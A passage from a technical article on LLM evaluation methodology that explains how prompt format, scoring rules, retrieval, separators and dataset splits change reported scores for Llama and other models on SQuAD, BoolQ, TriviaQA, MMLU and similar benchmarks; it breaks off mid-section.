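Some of the help is specific to the passage. People who write several questions about one paragraph tend to ask about different things, so a model can treat "1932" and "steel" as less likely to be the answer again, which leaves the flood. The pairs can also help with unanswerable questions, which often resemble answerable ones. If the prompt already included "What destroyed the wooden deck?" and its answer, the model could more easily identify a question about the *steel* deck as unanswerable.

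The order of the questions could reveal even more if the dataset lists a passage's answerable questions before its unanswerable ones. A single "unanswerable" in the prompt would then show that every later question about the passage is unanswerable too. Meta doesn't discuss this in its notes.

The pairs contain the reference answers, not the model's own, so a mistake on one question doesn't carry over to the next. Someone who asks a model about a document would rarely have correct answers to related questions. A standard harness task would not supply them either, because it fills its template from one dataset entry at a time and SQuAD stores each question as a separate entry. A user who runs SQuAD 2.0 in a harness with one example therefore gives the model a harder test than Meta's, although both tests have the same label.

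Meta hasn't published a score without the earlier pairs, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It probably varies between models, and would be largest for those that can find an answer but haven't learned how to abstain.

The same practice would explain the odd SQuAD results for Llama 2. If those prompts also included the earlier questions, even the "0-shot" prompts would have shown the models how to abstain, and further examples would have helped little. *Llama 2* lists the number of examples next to the scores but doesn't describe the prompt, so this is only an inference.

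### Meta's other reading comprehension settings

Meta's notes give these settings for the base Llama 3.1 models.

| Benchmark | Worked examples | How the model answers | Length limit | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1, plus earlier questions on the passage | Writes an answer | 32 tokens | Exact match |
| QuAC | 1 | Writes an answer | 32 tokens | F1 |
| DROP | 3, drawn at random from the training set for each question | Writes an answer | 32 tokens | F1 |
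| BoolQ | 0 | Chooses between the options | None needed | Accuracy |

Meta also used one worked example and exact match for two harder versions of SQuAD, called Dynabench SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD.

The 32-token limit hardly affects SQuAD, where answers are short, but it can cut off the longer answers in QuAC. Suppose the reference has 40 words and the model copies it perfectly, but the limit stops it after 25. Precision is 1, recall is 25/40, and F1 is

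$$F_1=\frac{2\times 25}{25+40}\approx 0.77$$

The model loses almost a quarter of the credit for an answer it was getting right. It would receive full credit in a harness with a higher limit.

On DROP, an answer limited to 32 tokens can still include the start of a new passage. Llama 3.1 8B would hardly have scored 59.5 with that text left in, so Meta must also have cut the output at a line break or something similar. The notes don't give a stop sequence for any of these benchmarks.

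A QuAC question such as "Did she win?" makes no sense without the earlier questions and answers, so they are part of the task. Meta doesn't say in its notes how many earlier pairs its prompts include, or whether it scores the opening questions of a dialogue, which HELM leaves out.

The settings matter most when comparing generations. The table below gives Meta's published scores for its smallest, 70B and largest models. Within each column, the shot count and the named metric are the same.

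| Model | SQuAD, 1-shot | QuAC, 1-shot | BoolQ, 0-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 62.3 | 32.0 | 76.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.3 | 39.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.4 | 44.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 44.9 | 75.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 80.0 | 39.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.6 | 49.3 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.6 | 51.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.8 | 51.1 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.3 | 53.6 | 80.0 |

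On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 405B scores 5.3 points below LLaMA-65B, a model from the previous year with less than a sixth of its parameters. Even Llama 2 13B scores higher, at 81.7. Chance can't explain this, since the standard error on BoolQ is about 0.7 points. A real decline would also be surprising, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports about 15 trillion training tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and the newer models do better on QuAC.

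Meta almost certainly changed its scoring rule for BoolQ, though "0-shot accuracy" describes both the old method and the new one. Touvron and colleagues used relative scores, which correct for a model's general preference for "yes" or "no". *Llama 2* repeats the first models' BoolQ scores unchanged, so Meta probably kept the rule for that generation. For Llama 3 and 3.1, Meta calls the metric "acc_char", the same name it uses for ARC-Challenge, where it compared the probabilities of the option letters. If BoolQ works the same way, the newer models had to choose a letter without any examples.

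The 3.8-point drop on SQuAD from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B is harder to explain. It equals about 450 questions, yet the two models score within half a point of each other on QuAC, BoolQ and DROP. Meta reports the same shot count and metric for both models and does not explain the drop. A change in how often the model abstains could account for it, because half of the SQuAD questions depend on abstention, but so could a change in the prompt.

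### Rerunning Meta's evaluations

Meta ran these tests in internal software. To let others check the results, it released data from its evaluations of public benchmarks, and its notes refer readers to this data for the exact SQuAD prompt. Anyone repeating the SQuAD test can therefore start from Meta's prompts instead of guessing the labels or the word for abstaining.

Meta also wrote a recipe for running some of the tests in EleutherAI's harness, which Meta says will "closely reproduce" the published scores on "selected tasks". The notes don't give the remaining differences or list the tasks, so it is unclear from them whether the recipe covers SQuAD, QuAC, BoolQ or DROP.

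The harness tasks that *LLAMA Evals* describes are also based on Meta's released data. They include three variants of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Users are meant to run them with a chat template and present each worked example as a separate conversation turn, which suits instruct models. Meta reports SQuAD, QuAC, BoolQ and DROP only for its base models, so this set-up doesn't fit those four benchmarks.

In independent reruns, a reasonable guess at the protocol can give a score several points away from the published one. Neural Magic followed Meta's prompts and came within 2 points of Meta's ARC-Challenge score. In *Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results*, chuckfinca started with the usual MMLU prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, with lettered options and "Answer:", and got 66.8 percent, compared with Meta's 73.1.

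Meta's higher figure comes from a 0-shot prompt, which has no worked examples, that asks the model to reason before it answers and allows up to 1,024 tokens. Its 5-shot test allows only 10 tokens, enough for little more than an answer letter. From Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 5-shot score rises by 0.9 points, from 68.5 to 69.4, while the 0-shot score rises by 7.7, from 65.3 to 73.0. The older model did better with five examples and the newer one with none, but the tests also differ in how much room they leave for reasoning, and most of the 7.7 points may come from better reasoning.

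## TriviaQA and other questions with and without retrieved text

Meta's report *Llama 2* gives the 13B base model a score of 79.6 on TriviaQA, with five worked examples in the prompt. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reran the same model, also with five examples, and got 69.6.

Jiang and colleagues mention one difference between their TriviaQA protocol and Meta's: "we do not provide Wikipedia contexts". This implies that Meta put Wikipedia text in its prompts. If so, Meta's test was open-book while Mistral's was closed-book, and the extra 10 points came from giving the model that text to read.

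The gap is large enough to change how Mistral 7B compares with Llama 2. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first Gemma models, lists the same Llama 2 scores as Meta's report and lower scores for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

| Model | Meta | Mistral's rerun | Gemma report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.1 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79.6 | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 7B | – | – | 63.4 |

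Mistral 7B is 0.3 points ahead of Llama 2 13B in Mistral's rerun but 17.1 points behind it in Google's table. Compared with Llama 2 7B, it is 6.1 points ahead in the rerun and 9.6 points behind in the table. Google's team wrote that it had followed Mistral's method as closely as possible for comparisons with Mistral, but its score for Mistral 7B is 7.4 points below Mistral's own. The row in Google's table almost certainly combines scores from at least two protocols.

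### Whether Meta supplied Wikipedia text

The scores with 64 examples are the best evidence that Meta didn't include the documents in its prompts. Meta's table includes the first Llama models, which have a limit of 2,048 tokens. A prompt with 64 examples therefore leaves about 31 tokens for each question and its answer. The average question is 14 words long, which leaves hardly any room for other text. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives an average document length of 2,895 words, so even one document of that length would exceed the limit.

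In Meta's table, LLaMA-13B scores 70.1 with no examples, 77.1 with five and 77.9 with 64. If the shorter prompts had included Wikipedia text, leaving it out of the 64-example prompt should have lowered the score. Meta also compared models limited to 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. With 64 examples, the models scored 53.7 and 52.2 on TriviaQA, so the longer limit didn't help.

Meta's later documents also suggest a closed-book test. In its notes on Llama 3.1, Meta describes in detail the passage and earlier questions in its SQuAD prompt, but for TriviaQA it lists only the Wikipedia validation set, five examples, exact match and a 24-token limit. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta-Llama-3-8B* lists TriviaQA under "knowledge reasoning" and SQuAD under "reading comprehension". The Llama 2 scores on that page are within 0.1 points of those in the 2023 report, so Meta probably hadn't changed its protocol.

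The statement from Mistral's team supports the other side. The team may have had inside knowledge, because Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril, who co-wrote the paper, had been core contributors to Llama 2. But it is hard to see how the team's description could be true of the 64-shot prompts.

### The sets of questions called TriviaQA

If Meta didn't supply text, the two teams may have asked different questions. Joshi and colleagues collected questions from 14 trivia websites, searched Bing for each one and downloaded the top ten pages. They also used software to find the people, places and things named in each question, and took the Wikipedia article on each. They discarded every page or article that didn't contain the answer. This produced several sets of questions.

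| Set | Development questions | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 9,951 | Questions with at least one web page that contains the answer |
| Wikipedia | 7,993 | Questions with at least one Wikipedia article that contains the answer |
| Web, verified | 322 | Questions that a person could answer from the web page |
| Wikipedia, verified | 297 | Questions that a person could answer from the articles |
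| Unfiltered | 11,313 | All questions, including those without a suitable document |

Papers also name the TriviaQA splits differently. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) lists 87,622 training questions and 11,313 development questions. *From Retrieval to Generation* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) lists 78,785 training questions, 8,837 development questions and 11,313 test questions. Its training and development sets add up to 87,622, so retrieval researchers evidently split the original training set in two and used the old development set as their test set, because the official test answers are hidden.

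Meta used the Wikipedia set. Its questions are probably easier even without the articles, because each answer appears in an article about something the question names, and language models train on Wikipedia. Jiang and colleagues don't say which set they used. If it was the unfiltered one, the numbers of correct answers for Llama 2 13B would be

$$0.796\times 7{,}993\approx 6{,}362\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.696\times 11{,}313\approx 7{,}874$$

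If the larger set includes the smaller one, the model answered 1,512 of the other 3,320 questions correctly, or 46 percent. That is believable for harder questions, so the choice of set could explain the whole gap.

It can't fully explain the change in Meta's TriviaQA scores, though. In the first LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues reported a closed-book score of 63.1 for LLaMA-13B with five examples on the "filtered dev set". The Llama 2 report gives the same model 77.1. Between the two papers, the LLaMA models' Natural Questions scores didn't change, while their TriviaQA scores rose by 12.8 to 14.1 points for every model size and number of examples.

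If the filtered set was the web set, which includes all the Wikipedia questions, LLaMA-7B's old score of 56.3 would mean about 5,602 correct answers out of 9,951. Its new score of 70.4 means about 5,627 out of 7,993. The model can't have got more questions right on part of the set than on all of it, so in that case Meta must also have changed something else. It might have accepted more names for each answer or extracted the answer from the output differently. Neither report mentions such a change.

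### Closed-book, supplied text and retrieved text

One TriviaQA question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. In a closed-book test, the model must produce the answer, *The Guns of Navarone*, without any accompanying text. In an open-book test, the prompt can include documents supplied with the dataset (supplied text) or passages that software finds by searching a large collection (retrieved text).

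The EvalScope harness supplies the retrieved text by default. According to its *TriviaQA* documentation, it uses the 7,993 Wikipedia questions with no worked examples, and the average prompt is 54,127 characters. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 13,500 tokens, more than three times Llama 2's context window. The longest prompt, at 691,325 characters, would exceed even a 128,000-token window. The shortest is 339 characters, mostly instructions, so at least one question comes with almost no text.

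Anyone who runs this task on a Llama model and compares the result with Meta's score is probably comparing two different tests, even though the benchmark name, split and questions are the same.

Some researchers run reading comprehension benchmarks without their passages. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) tests Llama and Qwen instruct models closed-book on SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with answers limited to five tokens. Many SQuAD questions are unclear without the passage because their writers had it in front of them. For example, "What destroyed the wooden deck?" has no clear answer unless the reader knows which bridge it is about. The five-token limit also penalises a model that starts with "The answer is".

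### Accepted names for an answer

About 93 percent of TriviaQA answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and Joshi and colleagues also accept Wikipedia's other names for those articles. The accepted answers for the musical *Sunset Boulevard* include "Sunset Blvd", "West Sunset Boulevard" and the misspelling "Sunset Bulevard". An evaluator who compares the output with only the main answer would mark all of these wrong.

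In TriviaQA, numbers and free-text answers have only one accepted form. Joshi and colleagues checked 100 answers that their scorer had marked wrong and found that three were valid but missing from the list of accepted answers. Another 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

Harnesses also differ in how they use the list. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* requires the whole answer to match one of the names, while EvalScope can check whether the output includes one of them. The second method is fairer to a model that answers in a sentence, but it could also reward a model that guesses several musicals if one of them is right.

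### How retrieval changes the score

With retrieval, the score depends on how often the retriever finds the answer and on what the model does with the text. If H is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer, r is the model's accuracy on those questions, and m is its accuracy on the rest, then

$$\text{score}=H\,r+(1-H)\,m$$

Retrieval tends to narrow the gaps between models, because a model doesn't need to recall an answer that is in the text it is given. Retrieval can also reverse the models' order. Suppose model A answers 85 percent of questions correctly when the retrieved text contains the answer and 20 percent when it doesn't, while the figures for model B are 80 and 30 percent. If the retriever finds the answer for 44 percent of questions, A scores 48.6 and B scores 52.0. If it finds the answer for 88 percent, A scores 77.2 and B scores 74.0.

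Real retrievers differ by about that much. Abdallah and colleagues measured the percentage of questions for which the answer appears in the first 1, 5 or 100 passages, using Wikipedia text from December 2018. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The other retrievers are neural networks that turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and compare them. DPR and MSS-DPR learned from questions paired with suitable passages, while Contriever learned from text alone.

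| Retriever | Natural Questions, first 1 | First 5 | First 100 | TriviaQA, first 1 | First 5 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.1 | 43.8 | 78.3 | 46.3 | 66.3 | 83.2 |
| Contriever | 22.2 | 47.3 | 80.6 | 34.2 | 59.5 | 82.9 |
| DPR | 48.7 | 68.8 | 85.7 | 57.5 | 72.4 | 85.1 |
| MSS-DPR | 50.2 | 71.9 | 88.1 | 61.6 | 75.2 | 86.6 |

The choice of retriever matters most when the prompt includes only a few passages. On Natural Questions, MSS-DPR is 28 points ahead of BM25 with five passages and 10 points ahead with 100. BM25 does much better on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, probably because trivia questions are full of names and other rare words.

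These figures somewhat overstate how much the text helps, since a passage can contain the answer without supporting it. A sentence that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film counts as a hit for the question above, even if it doesn't mention the Dodecanese Campaign.

Some systems replace the retriever with another language model, which writes a passage for each question. With one such system, GenRead, the first passage contains the answer for 69.4 percent of TriviaQA questions, more than with any retriever in the table. An open-weight model's score with GenRead would therefore depend partly on which facts the other model can produce.

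A reranker reorders the retrieved passages before the harness picks the first few. RankGPT, which uses a GPT model to sort them, raises BM25's top-1 retrieval accuracy on Natural Questions from 22.1 to 49.0 percent. UPR, which ranks each passage by how probable it makes the question, raises BM25's accuracy to 36.8 percent but lowers DPR's from 48.7 to 44.2. Reranking can't change top-100 accuracy because it only reorders the same 100 passages. Using RankGPT also makes an open-weight model's score depend on a commercial model that its owner may change or withdraw.

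**Corpus and date.** A retriever can't find an answer that isn't in its collection. A newer copy of Wikipedia can also lower a model's score, because some answers have changed since the benchmark appeared. If a question asks who holds a record and someone has since broken it, a model that reads the new article correctly gets no credit. The December 2018 copy is closer in time to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so it avoids some of these cases.

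**Passage length.** Abdallah and colleagues used 100-word passages, so five passages come to 500 words. Longer passages are more likely to include the sentence that explains the answer, but fewer of them fit in the prompt. If a report gives only the number of passages, readers can't work out how much retrieved text the prompt contained.

Joshi and colleagues had to cut each document to its first 800 words for BiDAF, an older system. Every question in the Wikipedia set originally had a document that contained the answer. After the cut, only 82.6 percent of the development questions still did, which limited the score BiDAF could reach.

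If the supplied text lacks the answer, a model's score depends on whether the evaluator tells it to use only the text or lets it also answer from memory. Joshi and colleagues found that the Wikipedia articles in TriviaQA contained enough information to answer 79.7 percent of the questions they checked, so a perfect reader restricted to the articles would score about 80 percent. Llama 2 70B scores 87.6 in Meta's test, apparently from memory, so this restriction could make a strong model score lower with the articles than without them.

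### More passages in a different order

Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the answer, but also adds text that can mislead the model. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off on 11 models. Five were open-weight, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and the rest came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The 1,891 test questions included 500 each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

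Each model answered without retrieval and then with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 passages. The passages for these two benchmarks came from a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues retrieved passages with BM25 and a neural retriever, and tried them in the retriever's order, in reverse order and in a reranker's order. If the text was too long for a model, they dropped the lowest-ranked passages.

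They measured three things:

- how often the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the one without it
- how often adding passages left the answer at least as good as with any smaller number
- how little the mark changed with the order of the passages

All the models scored above 75 percent on each measure, and Cao and colleagues describe their robustness as surprisingly good.

On the first measure, a score of 75 percent would still mean that retrieval made the answer worse in a quarter of cases. If a model got 60 percent of questions right without retrieval, it would lose 42 percent of those correct answers. The measure for order is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If a model gets a question right with two of the three orders and wrong with the other, σ is 0.47 and the measure is only 0.06. An average of 0.75 would therefore mean that the order changed the mark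 in about 27 percent of cases. The models scored above 75 percent, by amounts that varied with the task. A model that got every question wrong could also score well on all three measures.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much perfect robustness would raise scores by keeping each model's best answer to each question across all passage orders and all numbers of passages up to a given limit. This raised GPT-5's score by 8 points and that of the smallest Qwen model, which has 4 billion parameters, by 15, bringing the Qwen model close to GPT-5. Part of that gain comes from having up to 18 attempts with each retriever. A weaker model has more wrong answers to replace, so it would gain more from repeated attempts even if the passages made no difference.

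Other settings affected some model families more than others. Turning off reasoning hurt Qwen and GPT models most, even on Natural Questions, where the answer usually needs little reasoning. In another test, each model first answered from memory and was then given that draft answer along with the passages. Llama 3.3 70B's average score fell sharply. A draft can help a model keep a correct answer when the text is misleading, but it can also make the model keep a wrong one.

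### When retrieval hardly helps

Retrieval had much less effect on scores in the medical study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. They gave each of five models five documents per question and compared four retrieval methods and four document collections. The collections were 16.2 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed, passages from 18 textbooks, questions and answers from Yahoo Answers, and patients' questions with doctors' replies from the site HealthCareMagic.

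The open-ended questions were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The table shows averages over seven datasets, out of 100.

| Model | No retrieval | With PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.22 | 14.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.64 | 14.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.56 | 13.91 |
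| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.06 | 14.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.91 | 13.56 |

Llama 3.1 8B gains the most and overtakes Qwen2.5 72B, a model nine times its size. About 70 percent of Llama's gain comes from one dataset, BioASQ, which has 80 test questions with answers drawn from PubMed articles, the same source as the retrieved text. Without BioASQ, Llama's gain falls from 1.18 points to 0.41, and Qwen2.5 72B stays slightly ahead.

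Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of retriever or collection. The open-ended averages don't support this very well, because the best and worst models are only 1.31 points apart without retrieval, about as much as Llama 3.1 8B gains from PubMed. The multiple-choice results support it better, because Mistral 7B averages 75.7 percent over three sets of medical exam questions without retrieval, while Llama 3.1 70B averages 86.4.

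On those exams, retrieval often lowered the score. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8 percent to between 77.3 and 80.9, depending on the collection searched. With PubMed, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 86.4 to 86.9, and its lead over the 8B model grew from 3.6 points to 6.0.

Some of these differences are hard to attribute to the content of the retrieved text. On US medical licensing questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1 percent without retrieval, 81.1 percent with textbooks and 91.7 percent with Yahoo Answers. It seems unlikely that Yahoo Answers is that much more useful than textbooks for a medical exam. The textbook passages may also have changed the form of the model's answers, which could make them harder to parse.

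Retrieved text can narrow the gap between two models when it supplies facts that the weaker one lacks. When both models can already answer most of the questions without it, as on the medical exams, the text may mainly test how well each model answers despite unneeded material. The two studies therefore don't support a general rule that retrieval brings the scores of model families closer together.

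### Letting the model search

In the tests so far, the harness retrieves the text and puts it in the prompt. Current models can also use a search tool, in which case whether a search is run and what it looks for depend on the model.

Cao and colleagues tested part of this change with a simulated tool that returned the documents they had already retrieved. Claude models did better when the documents came in a tool response than in the prompt. When models could choose whether to use the tool, Claude and Gemini models called it more than 99 percent of the time, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 87 percent and GPT-5 33 percent. Qwen and GPT models also became less accurate and less consistent in this setting. Comparisons between model families can therefore depend on how the same documents reach the model. Llama models weren't in this part of the study because they lack built-in support for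 such tools.

With a live search engine, the documents change too. The model writes a query, reads the results, perhaps searches again, and then answers. The evaluator marks the answer as usual, but the score now also depends on the search company's index and ranking that day, the pages that were online, and any limit on the number of searches. Another team can run the same weights with the same prompt a month later, but it can't get the old search results back.

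A model that searches the live web may also find the benchmark itself. Joshi and colleagues had this problem in 2017 when they used Bing to collect documents for TriviaQA. They removed the trivia sites that their questions came from, along with any page whose address contained "trivia", "question" or "answer". Copies of the dataset have now been online for years. Without a similar filter, the model could find a copy and take the answer from it instead of working it out from a document.

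If an evaluator saves the queries, pages and date of each search, others can check the marking and see what the model read. But the saved log doesn't allow a fair test of a different model, which would write its own queries and need results that nobody saved. To compare two models fairly, both need to search the same fixed collection, as in the retrieval studies above, although this is less like the way people use models.

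## Prompt templates and separators

Two evaluators can use the same questions, worked examples and scoring rule and still get different scores because they lay out the prompt differently. The three MMLU codebases differed in both their scoring rules and a few labels, so we can't tell from their scores how much the labels mattered. Other researchers have varied only the layout.

### Formatting and paraphrases

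*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after labels and option numbering. For the footbridge passage, one format might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, and another "PASSAGE -" and "ANSWER -" on the same line. The study tested ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with the same worked examples in the same order. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points.

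A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one model in a pair led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14 percent of the time. This was true both for Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B and for Llama 2 7B and Falcon-7B.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instruction instead. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, removed the faulty ones by hand, and kept roughly 200 per task. Many of the tasks were simple word puzzles, such as writing a word without a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, a small Google model, by 28 points on average, and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, the next size up, by 46. On a harder reasoning task, T0pp ranked first among the models with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

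Each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, so a single score has a standard error of up to 5 points, and some of the pairs with the largest gaps are probably partly due to chance. But the choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of 25 tasks, so chance doesn't explain the overall effect.

### Thirty separators

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. With "#" as the separator, an answer runs straight into the next question, as in "Answer:B#Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?"

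They ran instruct models in the LM Evaluation Harness on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge. The table gives each model's lowest and highest percent accuracy over the 30 separators.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7–52.0 | 22.3–51.4 | 41.9–47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1–65.0 | 77.6–82.6 | 47.0–48.8 |
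| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8–60.2 | 65.0–81.4 | 59.2–69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2–80.2 | 35.0–74.9 | 67.2–69.8 |

On MMLU, the spread is at least 16 points for every model. It is much smaller on ARC-Challenge, possibly because Su and colleagues edited the harness's standard ARC task, which doesn't show the model the answer options. A model that doesn't have to answer with a letter has less to learn from the examples.

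The separator also changes which model leads. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B is 18.6 points ahead of Gemma 2 9B with a colon and 7.7 points behind it with "#". In Su and colleagues' full results for the three smaller models, Qwen leads with 25 of the separators, Gemma with five and Llama 3.1 8B with none, although Llama comes within 1.3 points of the lead with a dollar sign. These results don't support the paper's claim that the right separator can put any model in the lead.

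These MMLU scores are all low for these models. Llama 3.1 8B reaches 52.0 at best, while Meta reports 69.4 with five examples. Su and colleagues say they aimed for a consistent protocol rather than the highest scores, and they put all the examples and the test question in a single user message. They didn't test a blank line as a separator, which Meta used between examples for the first LLaMA models, because it takes two characters. The spreads may therefore be larger than they would be with a more usual prompt.

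#### The proposed mechanism

To find out why the separator matters, Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of keys and values and asked it to return the value for one key. Its accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. They also measured how strongly the requested key affected the output, relative to the other keys. This score was 25 percent higher when the separator was a line break than when it was a space. They conclude that a good separator steers the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

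The evidence for this is fairly thin, covering one model, one pair of separators and a task unlike the benchmarks. The method, feature ablation, removes parts of the input and records how the output changes, so it measures influence on the answer rather than attention. If a model gives the right value more often, the right key will have more influence on its output. The result fits this explanation but would also fit other explanations.

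#### The remedies

Su and colleagues tested a remedy that names the separator at the top of the prompt, with a line such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by" followed by the character. They tried it on both Llama models and Qwen, and the average score across separators rose on all three benchmarks. On MMLU it rose by about 3 points for each Llama model and by 14.2 for Qwen. On CommonsenseQA it rose by more than 25 points for both Llama models, but the original prompt there had no introductory line, so some of that gain may come from having any instruction at all.

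They describe the remedy as making models more robust, but a higher average can come with a wider spread. In their full results, the spread shrank in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and grew in four. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, it rose from 29.1 to 46.4 points.

Su and colleagues also recommend using a line break or an exclamation mark as the separator, both of which did well across the models. The third remedy, training on varied separators, didn't help. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on public instruction data, the version trained with random separators scored slightly lower on MMLU than the one trained with ordinary line breaks.

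More surprisingly, neither version was sensitive. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 3B model's MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0 to 58.1, all higher than the 8B model's best score. A small Llama model therefore doesn't necessarily have a large spread. Su and colleagues give no scores for the 3B model before fine-tuning, so the training may have removed the sensitivity or the model may never have had much.

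### Does size predict the spread?

Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier overall than the 8B model. Its spread was smaller on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but larger on CommonsenseQA. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, examined the same question in smaller models. They audited 15 open-weight models and compared spreads for the ten instruct models, using 500 questions per benchmark. The spread covers four prompts: a paraphrase, one with the instruction moved, one with three worked examples and one that only implies the task. They left out a fifth prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, because their scoring rule parsed the answers incorrectly.

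The table gives the spreads in points for two question answering benchmarks and for AG News, where the model sorts news items by topic.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 46.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 53.6 |
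| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 37.0 | 15.6 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 7.0 | 56.8 | 26.0 | 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 23.6 |

Model size doesn't predict the spread here, with rank correlations of 0.02 on ARC-Challenge, 0.30 on MMLU-Pro and −0.24 on AG News. The audit covers only ten models, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and a moderate link is still possible. Even so, size is a poor guide for an individual model. Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B are about the same size, but their spreads on ARC-Challenge are 4.6 and 37.0 points.

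The smallest spreads are close to what chance would produce. A score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so even if the prompt made no difference, the best and worst of four such scores would differ by up to about 4 points on average. The largest spread, for the DeepSeek model, may be partly due to how answers were scored. That model tends to reason before it answers, and the main scoring rule takes the answer letter from the start of the output or of its last line.

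Much of the AG News spread comes from the position of the instruction. The five main models scored 23 to 47 points lower when the instruction came before the news item rather than next to the request for an answer. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, the same change moved scores by at most 6.3 points in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a long question makes the task clear by itself, while a single sentence could be text to classify or text to continue, but they didn't test this.

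### Searching for a better prompt on BoolQ

If wording can lower a model's score so much, a search for better wording might recover some of the lost points. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tried this with SmolLM3-3B on BoolQ. They used GEPA, in which another language model reads the tested model's mistakes and proposes new prompts. Each search could add a system prompt and an extra instruction to the plain prompt, and kept whichever version scored best on 150 validation questions.

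On 1,572 test questions, the plain prompt scored 84.1 percent. Two searches for a better prompt were each allowed 6,000 scored answers, nearly four times the number of test questions. One produced a prompt that scored 83.8. The other tested more than 30 prompts and selected the plain one it had started from, so its score was also 84.1. For Qwen3-1.7B, the plain prompt scored 79.3, and the prompts from the two searches scored 79.9 and 78.0. The standard error is about 1 point, so none of these differences means much.

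The same method did find better prompts for Financial PhraseBank, where the model judges the sentiment of sentences from financial news. SmolLM3's accuracy rose from 61.5 percent to 75.7 in one search and 73.9 in the other. The difference may be that BoolQ's task is clearer. A yes-or-no question about a passage needs little explanation, but for Financial PhraseBank the model has to learn what the annotators meant by "neutral" news.

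### Chat templates

For an instruct model, the layout also includes the chat template, which ends the prompt with a marker that opens the model's reply. Without the template's markers, the prompt is plain text, which the model may continue as a document or fill in as a form.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, measured the effect on Natural Questions, using prompts that included the passage containing the answer. The original instruction was to answer in at most five tokens, or with "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain an answer, and the software cut every output at 15 tokens. An output counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The scores below are percentages.

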